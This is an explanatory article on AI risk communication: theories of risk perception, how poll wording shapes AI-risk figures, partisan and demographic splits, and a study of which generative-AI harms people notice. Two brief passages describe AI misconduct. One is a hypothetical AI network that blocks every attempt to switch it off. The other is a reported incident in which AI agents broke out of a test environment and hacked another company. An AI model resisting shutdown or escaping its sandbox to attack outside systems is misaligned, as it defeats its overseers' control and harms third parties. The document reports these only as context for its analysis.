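# Communicating AI risks to the public: how differing beliefs shape what messages achieve

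## AI risk communication and why people judge the same risk differently

AI risk communication is the exchange of information and views about the dangers of artificial intelligence between the people who build, study or regulate it and the people it may affect. It is a young branch of risk communication, and most of its concepts come from research since the 1970s on how people hear about and react to hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and toxic waste.

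Risk communication is an exchange in which many parties send messages, answer and object. *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), written by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, separates this process from a risk message, which one party sends. The report broke with the view, held by many people, that risk communication was a set of messages that experts send to everyone else. A message can do what its sender hoped and still leave the public debate worse informed.

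Many groups communicate about AI risk. Researchers publish findings and sign open letters. Companies release safety reports about models that they also sell. Campaign groups run advertisements, governments issue guidance, and journalists choose which of these messages reach a general audience. Members of the public also talk to one another. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people present chatbots and similar systems in health, draws on material from TikTok and Reddit as well as news articles, research press releases and YouTube.

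Few of these speakers are neutral. The National Research Council observed that the parties most eager to talk about a risk often have the most at stake in the decision. Its example was the chemical EDB, which had contaminated food. In 1984 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency described EDB as a long-term problem that existing guidelines handled adequately. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were removing grain products from shelves, food-industry experts were playing down the danger, and environmental scientists were attacking the government for doing nothing.

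### What a communicator may want

A communicator may want to inform people, to persuade them or to mobilise them. Success means something different in each case.

Informing succeeds when people understand an issue well enough to choose by their own values and are satisfied that they know enough, whatever they choose. As the National Research Council noted, a person who fully understands the dangers of smoking or skydiving may continue to do either. Persuasion succeeds when people come to believe what the sender wanted them to. Mobilisation succeeds when they act, for example by phoning a senator, joining a group or changing their vote. The council treated changes of belief and action together, as "influence". For AI it helps to separate them, because someone can agree that AI is dangerous and still do nothing, perhaps for lack of efficacy (the belief that something can be done and that it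 would work).

Informing people about AI risk and persuading them are separate outcomes. A reader might follow a pamphlet's evidence that AI could cause human extinction and still conclude that the risk is small enough to live with. The pamphlet would have informed this reader but failed to persuade them. A slogan might persuade ten thousand people to make phone calls without teaching them anything about AI.

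In practice, communicators mix these aims. In interviews for *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, 22 government practitioners named educational goals such as spreading knowledge, 13 named influencing what people do, and five named promoting legitimacy and trust, with individuals often giving several goals. Mixing aims can do damage when the sender hides it. In 1976, during a California referendum on nuclear power, the San Francisco office of a federal energy agency handed out 78,000 pamphlets defending the industry's safety. According to the National Research Council, this led to a critical report from government auditors, outrage in Congress and a loss of credibility for the agency. The council thought officials should meet a stricter standard than advocacy groups or companies because officials hold a public trust. It ruled out deception for everyone but could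 not agree on a rule for which lesser techniques of influence officials may use.

### Which danger, and how much it counts

People who argue about "AI risk" often have different dangers in mind. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. This could happen if a network of AI systems that runs factories and power grids pursued a goal nobody intended and blocked every attempt to switch it off. Present harms are harms AI already causes or is close to causing, such as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. Some critics hold that talk of existential risk makes people care less about present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

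A second distinction is between risk perception and salience. Risk perception is how likely, bad and worrying a person thinks a danger is, whatever experts estimate. Pollsters can measure worry by asking about it. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people name or act on. A voter may tell a pollster that she is "very concerned" about AI, but list rent, health care and crime when asked to name the country's main problems, and vote on those. Media coverage is especially relevant to salience. Zhou and colleagues draw on agenda-setting theory, which holds that the press has much more power over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them.

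### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychometric account, which rests on rating scales, is one of the oldest explanations of why people judge risks differently. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, is a classic statement of it. Slovic started from the concern that officials who do not understand how people think about risk may write well-intended policies that fail.

The method goes back to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. They rated how voluntary, immediate and new each risk was, how well the people exposed to it understood it, how well science understood it, and how far a person could control it by skill or care. They also rated whether it killed people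 one at a time or many at once, how much gut-level dread people felt about it, and how likely death was if something went wrong.

Answers to these questions tend to be correlated, so the researchers could summarise them in two dimensions. "Dread risk" describes how catastrophic, fatal and frightening a hazard seems, and "unknown risk" describes how new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood it seems. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 items had barely changed, but dread now counted for more. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year.

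An AI catastrophe of the kind described above would sit near the bad end of almost every scale. Nobody would volunteer for it, no personal skill would avert it, it would strike everyone at once, and scientists understand it poorly. The psychometric account predicts that people who think it possible will judge it a grave risk, even though it has not killed anyone. A chatbot that helps with homework, by contrast, is voluntary, familiar and apparently under control. Two people may therefore disagree about "AI" because one is rating the catastrophe and the other the chatbot. The account explains well why nuclear power frightens people more than cars do, but less well why one person fears nuclear power and a neighbour does not.

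### Values and group loyalty

Cultural cognition is one explanation for why people judge the same risk differently. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term for people's tendency to perceive risks in ways that fit their values. The idea draws on Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that a person's views on different dangers are connected because they express one outlook on society.

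Kahan and his co-authors infer in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* that groups credit or dismiss evidence about risk according to how they think society should be organised. They grant that people have biases and use mental shortcuts, a common explanation for why people misjudge risks. But these biases affect everybody, and there is no reason to expect them to affect people with one set of values more than another. If biases fully explained disagreements over risk, errors would be scattered across the population. Instead, these disagreements tend to divide people by their values, with individualists, for example, relatively dismissive of environmental dangers.

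Kahan's study of climate change, nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns presented evidence that people's values also shape what they believe experts agree on. Citing experts may therefore fail to settle a dispute. An open letter from AI scientists, for example, may reassure or alarm only people who were already willing to regard its signatories as authorities.

People may doubt a warning that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, could cause human extinction for different reasons. A listener who dislikes regulation may hear it as a case for government licences and look for reasons to doubt it. Another, who distrusts large companies, may accept that hiring software discriminates but dismiss the extinction warning because AI executives have repeated it. These examples are illustrations, and there is less direct evidence on AI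 than on climate. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), citing earlier work by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, reports that individualists tend to view AI more positively. This is a correlation, and it concerns attitudes to AI in general rather than judgements about extinction. Other researchers use statistical clustering of survey answers to find segments, or groups of people with similar attitudes. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies this method to a national Pew Research Center survey to test whether Americans who differ over AI also differ over dangers on the road, as Douglas and Wildavsky's theory would predict.

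### The picture already in the head

Fischhoff, Granger Morgan and their colleagues noticed that people often have little use for a number. They want to know how a hazard works, so that they can operate a machine safely or follow a public argument. People also fit any new fact into a mental model, the working picture they already have of the process.

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes a procedure for designing risk messages. Researchers first draw an influence diagram, a chart of the factors that create and control the hazard, according to current science. They then interview laypeople, using both open and structured questions, and map the answers onto the chart. The comparison shows which links people understand, miss or get wrong. Communicators write the message only after this comparison, so that it fills the gaps and corrects the errors.

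Zhou and colleagues point out that people bring expectations to chatbots from earlier technologies and even from human relationships. A chatbot composes new text from learned patterns, so it can invent a court case that no document contains. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine will hear about the invented case and conclude that a false document got into its files and that the files need cleaning up. Repeating "chatbots make mistakes" will not help this person much, because it is consistent with their mistaken view.

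The approach needs an expert diagram to compare people's beliefs with. One could quickly draw this diagram for voice-cloning fraud, but experts on existential risk disagree about which links exist. A communicator who presents one school's diagram of existential risk as the correct model is therefore persuading rather than informing.

### The objection to "they just don't know enough"

In the early 1980s, much of the field of risk communication treated expert estimates as objective and lay views as irrational, and tried to bring lay views into line with the experts' estimates. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* recounts that this approach became known as the deficit model because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. Fischhoff mocked it and several later approaches in a list of strategies that all begin "All we have to do is". The list starts with getting the numbers right,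 telling people the numbers and explaining them, and later includes showing people that they have accepted similar risks before and treating them nicely.

His central objection is that experts and laypeople can agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree on how risky it is. Laypeople may give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe, and how much weight it deserves is a policy question that measurement cannot settle. Even the expert's choice of unit reflects a value judgment, since counting lost years of life rather than early deaths gives extra weight to the young. Similarly, someone who would rather spend public money on helping today's fraud victims than on reducing a small chance of extinction from AI has not necessarily misunderstood the risks.

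If so, communicators should listen as well as talk. Laypeople often know things that experts do not, such as how a safety rule works in practice or, in a teacher's case, how pupils really use chatbots. The National Research Council describes how ECOFLO sought to build a hazardous-waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, where an earlier firm had failed after residents could get no answers to their questions. ECOFLO's manager consulted neighbours, ministers, the fire department and environmentalists, opened the company's plant to visitors and changed the plans in response. The final public hearing in 1985 took 15 minutes. The council conceded that this was an easier case than most. AI is harder still in one respect, because the public cannot inspect a future superintelligence as visitors could inspect ECOFLO's plant.

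Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, find that many practitioners still work mainly at the first three items on Fischhoff's list. They would move partnership with the public up to second place, after getting the numbers right. They also accept that persuasion is sometimes warranted, when there is a clear ethical reason for it, and that organisations still seldom evaluate whether their communication works. The case for two-way exchange therefore rests at least as much on the public's right to a say as on evidence that it works. Exchange does not guarantee agreement either, and Fischhoff himself hoped for "fewer, but better conflicts".

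### What a survey experiment adds to a poll

A poll alone cannot show that a message works. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments.

A poll can estimate how many people are worried about AI. If it also finds that people who have read extinction warnings worry more than people who have not, the warnings may have caused the worry, or worried people may seek out warnings, and the poll cannot show which.

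In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts. With 1,000 respondents, for example, they might assign 500 to read an extinction warning and 500 to a control group that reads something unrelated or nothing. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry. Everyone then rates their worry from 1 to 7. If the warning's readers average 4.8 and the control group 4.4, the estimated effect of the warning is 0.4 points. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.5), the standard error is 1.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.09, so the true effect probably lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Without the control group, the researchers could not tell whether the warning had changed anyone's worry. Random assignment does not make the 1,000 people representative of the country, which depends on how the researchers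 recruited them.

Many such experiments compare frames, the aspects of an issue that a message emphasizes, like jobs, children or extinction. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, for different descriptions of identical facts. In one study that the National Research Council cites, a vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. AI messages about jobs and extinction, however, make different claims. If one affects people more, the cause may be the claim, the wording or the evidence offered, and a simple comparison of the two messages will not show which.

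Respondents also try to work out what a study is for. Someone who reads three paragraphs on human extinction and is then asked "How worried are you about AI?" can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. If such guessing shifts people's answers, the shift is called a demand effect. A control group does not remove it, because only the people who read the warning received the hint. To limit this, researchers can disguise the study's purpose among other questions, ask again some weeks later, or record what people do, such as whether they sign a petition. A show of hands after a public talk is more prone to the effect than an anonymous questionnaire because the speaker is in the room.

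## What people told pollsters about AI risk in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might endanger humanity and that companies were developing it too fast. Perhaps a third thought the danger was high. The reported size of each group depends heavily on the wording of the question, the answers offered, and which answers are added together for a headline.

Politico, CBS News, Quinnipiac University and the Associated Press all polled the public between 13 and 28 September, shortly after AI insiders had publicly warned about their own industry. ABC News and the Washington Post followed in October.

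### How 63% comes about

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Most of the remaining 15% presumably did not know.

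The answers of the 2,064 people polled can be summarized accurately in several ways. The headline figure of 63% (17 + 20 + 26), which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds", includes people who called the risk "moderate". Without them the figure is 37%, and "almost certain" alone gives 17%. Among the 85% who rated the risk, 74% (63/85) saw at least a moderate one. One could even present the poll as reassuring, since 48% (26 + 22) thought the risk moderate at most and only 37% thought it worse than that.

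Most of the difference comes from the word "moderate". One person who picks it may mean a one-in-three chance and another a one-in-a-thousand chance, and people who have never thought about a question often choose a middle answer. Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "terrified", but they are a majority only if the moderate answers are counted.

From 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The first two groups make up the 73% in the release's title. These answers don't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

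The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll (9 to 13 October, 2,545 adults) used a stricter threshold. Asked about several possible consequences of AI, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Before the September warnings, 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument thought extinction likely. The strong answers in these four polls run from 27% to 38%, a narrower range than one would guess from the headlines.

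Extinction also came last among the five risks that ABC's report lists. Larger shares saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw a threat to workers, while 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). If a communicator says only "AI risk", many listeners will therefore think of hacking or job losses.

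### Middle answers and unsure respondents

Answers to questions about AI in general show the same sensitivity. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% took the middle answer. The ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% said good, with almost nobody in between. Across these surveys, the positive share ranged from 9% to 42% in the same country within four months.

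Pew's middle group, who are equally concerned and excited, can be counted with either side. One could write that 89% of Americans are at least as concerned as excited, or that 46% are at least as excited as concerned. Roser's main finding, that opinion leans negative, is still fairly safe because negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. It is much harder to say how negative opinion is.

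Offering "not sure" as an answer also changes results. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly and about 27% about right. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share saying too fast, 63%, but only 19% saying about right and 2% too slowly. Pew had offered "not sure", and 16% chose it. The comparison is loose because the polls were seven months apart and used different panels, but it suggests that some people who call the pace "about right" have no real opinion, while most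 who say "too fast" do have one.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, by post or telephone. He left out panels that anyone can join because they can give badly wrong results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, relies on people who sign up.

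Margins of error do not cover this problem. Public First's margin of 2.2 points for its Politico poll matches the formula for a simple random sample: 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) ≈ 0.022. AP-NORC had slightly more respondents but gave a margin of 2.9 points, presumably because it allowed for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. The smaller margin does not mean the Politico poll is more accurate.

### Stop, pause or slow down

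Support for halting AI development varied even more than belief in the danger, largely because pollsters offered different alternatives. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. The pause got 48% support and continuing got 31%, with 22% undecided. Quinnipiac offered four options. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad.

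These results are compatible. Suppose both samples held the same views, and everyone who would choose "stop" from four options would choose "pause" from two. Then about 18 of the 47 percentage points for slowing down would also have gone to the pause, the closest option available. The other 29 points would have split between carrying on and not knowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

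Two polls that asked about a pause as a proposal found higher support. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. The polling group Data for Progress presented a pause as a bill, and over two-thirds backed it, according to Common Dreams.

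| Poll | How the question put it | Support for a stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | One of four options, next to slowing down | 30% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | One of two, against continuing | 48% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress | A bill | Over two-thirds |

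Campaigners could honestly cite the last row, and AI companies could honestly cite the first. The most defensible summary is probably that about three-quarters of Americans want AI development to go slower, and that fewer than half of those would choose a full stop over a slowdown. Many also want things that may conflict. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and El Balad reports that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

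### Where the parties differ

Politico's poll found little difference between the parties on how dangerous AI is. About 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In the breakdown of answers in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. The groups differed more on the answer "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

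Harris and Trump voters were further apart on what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly even, at 44% to 40%. A majority of Trump voters saw a real chance of catastrophe, and many of them still wanted development to continue. Someone who expects China to build the same systems anyway could consistently hold both views.

Other polls suggest weaker agreement between the parties on the danger. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. It is fair to say the parties agree that there is at least an appreciable risk, but Democrats were more likely to be strongly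 worried.

The party gap also depends on which danger the pollster names. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking. For economic inequality, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk, a gap of 30 points. Cultural cognition would predict roughly this, since inequality is already a partisan issue, while almost everyone opposes hacking. Extinction, with a gap of 16 points, seems to be in between.

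Agreement between the parties also depends on the remedy. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to each of two goals, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held these views, but the parties divided over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

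Party positions on AI are also fairly new. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 70% of Trump voters thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In a poll from late May 2026, YouGov (2026) still found the parties close, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

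Trump had meanwhile called the warnings a "hoax", and Republicans may have followed his lead. The evidence is only suggestive, because YouGov and AP-NORC recruit people differently and any two pollsters' results can differ by several points. If Republicans did follow him, a warning that reached both parties in May would have met more resistance from them in October, even with the same wording.

### Age, sex and income

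Young adults have recently become among the most worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had said so. Among people over 30, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of under-30s and 60% of people aged 60 or over thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

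These are also the people who use AI most. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reporting a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI monthly. Heavy users should be the calmest on a simple reading of the psychometric account, since AI is familiar to them. They may be calm about chatbots but worried about something else, such as finding a job.

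Differences by sex are less well documented. In the same Fox News poll, eight in ten respondents preferred careful development of AI to rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and women were more likely to do so than men. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably, about the same share as among Democrats (61%) and independents (64%).

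The evidence on how views of AI vary with income is mixed. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. But in the Fox News poll, 49% of voters who earned $50,000 or more expected AI to widen income inequality, compared with 37% of those who earned less. In the ABC poll, similar majorities at all income levels saw a high risk that AI would widen inequality. Poorer people may be more likely than richer people to think AI is bad for them, but no more likely to think it is bad for society.

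### Other countries

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI by international standards, but not uniquely so. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor. On average, 51% of people said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 50% said nervous. In Britain, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, only 29% were excited and 62% were nervous. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries. Excitement is more common in Asia and Latin America.

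Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so one person can report both. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an average of 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous, both higher than in any other age group. The two figures total 108%, so at least 8% must feel both, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that the two feelings often occur in the same people. Pew's question makes people weigh one feeling against the other, so many who feel both would fall in its middle category. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

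*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup also found more fear for the future in wealthy countries, which tended to have many daily users of AI. People in these countries may have more to lose from change, or they may hear more warnings. None of these international figures is about extinction. A Briton who is nervous about "products and services using AI" may be thinking of a bank's chatbot.

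### The Reuters figure that did not move

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. That was about the same share as in August 2025, even though in the year between, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

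These results do not show that the warnings failed. There was no control group of voters who had spent the year without them, and the figure might otherwise have fallen as people got used to AI. The question is also about what AI *could* do, so a voter whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 20% would probably say yes both times. Opposite shifts among voters can also cancel out. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of adults thought AI could threaten civilisation, almost the same figure as in 2026, but Trump's voters were then the more worried side. The questions were not identical, but the total seems to have stayed level while the other party's voters became the more worried side.

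Quinnipiac's polls are a useful check because they included the same question before and after the September warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. With samples of 1,397 and 1,202 people, the margin of error on the change between them is nearly five points, so the polls could have missed a small rise but not a large one. However, one would not expect warnings about extinction to have much effect on answers to a question about daily life.

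The share of people who are strongly worried about AI has risen more. The December 2025 Fox News poll found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years and up 13 among those under 30. The likeliest explanation for the flat Reuters figure is that most people willing to accept that AI *could* endanger humankind had done so by 2025. Further warnings can still make these people more worried, but a yes-or-no question about whether the danger is possible will not measure that.

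### How firmly people hold these views, and whether they act

People probably improvise many of their answers about AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the general public does not think about AI often. On some questions, the share who say they are not sure reaches the high teens or low twenties in percent. A single round of interviews cannot show how firm opinions are, but a pollster could test this by returning to the same people months later, or by giving them a counter-argument and asking again.

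People who worry about AI also don't necessarily rank it among their most important issues. In The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction was likely. Most of the few voters who prioritized AI therefore seem to have done so for other reasons.

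People could name only two issues, so a voter who cares about extinction may have put two others first, and "don't care" is too strong. AI had also ranked low among public problems in 2025. The finding predates the September warnings, which may have raised AI's rank without changing how many people say they are worried.

Stated intentions are a weak guide to action too. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of voters in Quinnipiac's poll said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. The question left out every other issue on which candidates differ. In a real election, the guardrails would have to matter more to a voter than a candidate's views on taxes or abortion, and the voter would have to believe the promise. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

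Some people who worry about AI also feel they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, expected self-driving trucks to take jobs like his and brought up the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pollsters would record his concern but miss his low sense of efficacy unless they asked about it.

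Data centres may be different in this respect. Nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll opposed one in their own community, including 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Their reasons included noise, energy use and harm to the environment. People can take such complaints to a local planning board.

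## What people notice and miss about generative AI risks

Pollsters usually name a danger and ask people how much it worries them, so the answers do not show whether people would have thought of the danger themselves or how they imagine it happening. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) investigated both in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* by asking 960 Americans open questions about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Participants often mentioned false or poor answers, which users can see for themselves, but seldom mentioned how companies collect data or how people use AI to hurt others.

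### How the survey worked

The researchers started from failure modes, the recurring ways that an AI system, its makers or its users cause harm. In a hallucination, for example, a system states something false as if it were fact. Problematic data collection includes taking people's data without their consent, and malicious use includes fraud and fake pornography. The team wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of 12 failure modes, and based many of them on reported incidents. Eight experts checked whether each scenario fitted its failure mode, and the team reassigned two as a result.

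Each scenario concerned a fictional AI tool, usually a chatbot called Waso, and came in two versions. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The short version ends there, while in the long version Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts. Readers of the short version said what could go wrong and how likely it was. Readers of the long version rated how likely such an event was. Both groups then described a possible consequence. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario.

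Before the scenarios, participants also explained what they thought of generative AI's capabilities and impact. At the end, they said who should deal with its potential harms.

The team recruited participants in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. 93% of them used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that year. The results describe people who know chatbots well, so unfamiliarity with the product cannot explain most of what they missed.

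### What people named

When participants explained their view of AI's capabilities, 54.8% said only positive things. Hallucination came up in 15.3% of answers and poor-quality output, such as wordy replies, in 10.5%. Asking what could go wrong in a particular scenario raised these shares to 26.7% and 27.8%.

Of the answers about AI's impact, 42.9% were again purely positive. The most common worries were job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The researchers had a category for human extinction but do not report it among the common answers.

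Respondents to a national survey were more pessimistic. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and let them answer some questions in their own words. In the chapter on those answers, *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% rated the risks to society as high. People who rated AI negatively most often said that it erodes human abilities and connections.

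The scenarios led people to mention a wider range of dangers, which depended heavily on the setting. In the nut-allergy scenario, 17 of the roughly 20 people who read the long version mentioned bodily injury. In another, someone writing a trivia quiz gets an answer from Waso that no African country's name starts with K. The researchers classed both errors as failures of common sense, but readers of the quiz scenario worried about spreading false beliefs and losing trust.

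### What people overlooked

Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or problematic data collection, although both are common in records of actual harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by cause in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sometimes assigning several causes to one incident. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, problematic data collection to 86 and hallucination to 56.

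One likely reason people miss some risks is that they notice what happens to them. Chatbot users see its mistakes, but most of the reported incidents harmed people who were not using the tool, such as a woman whose face a stranger put into a pornographic video. Non-users named data collection more often than users did, and one called generative AI a product of theft and plagiarism. Such objections may be why some people do not use it.

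These counts probably overstate the gap. Participants mostly had to imagine themselves as the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking of users as culprits. Most scenarios also concerned a chatbot, which gave participants good reason to think of false answers first. In the incident records, hallucination was common among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the leading cause of incidents involving images, video and audio. Incident databases also tend to over-represent sensational events like deepfakes and miss harms that build up slowly.

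People can also overlook a danger that they would consider likely if told about it. Everyone who read that students were using Waso to write their essays thought this very likely to happen in real life. Only one reader thought it very likely that Waso would reply with gibberish. In general, participants rated failures caused by users as more likely than technical ones, even though technical ones came to mind more easily.

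### Research that assumes the tools work

Researchers who study how people perceive AI risk often ask about bias, privacy, job loss or declining social skills. Li and colleagues object that in asking these questions, researchers tend to assume that the product works. A worker replaced by AI, for example, has usually lost the job to a system that can do it, or that the employer thinks can do it. When these participants looked for faults, they mentioned malfunction most often, and a questionnaire that listed only such dangers would have missed it.

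Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics and policymakers, as well as salespeople, often assume AI systems do what their makers advertise. One of their examples is MIDAS, a system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people in Michigan for unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy. People can debate whether such a system is fair or transparent without asking whether it detects fraud.

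AI has become far more capable since 2022, so it is out of date to call fears about losing control of it "extremely premature," as Raji and colleagues did. Their point still matters for surveys, because a capable system can also give wrong answers. Someone who is very concerned about AI because it makes things up may find a warning about superintelligence hard to believe, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

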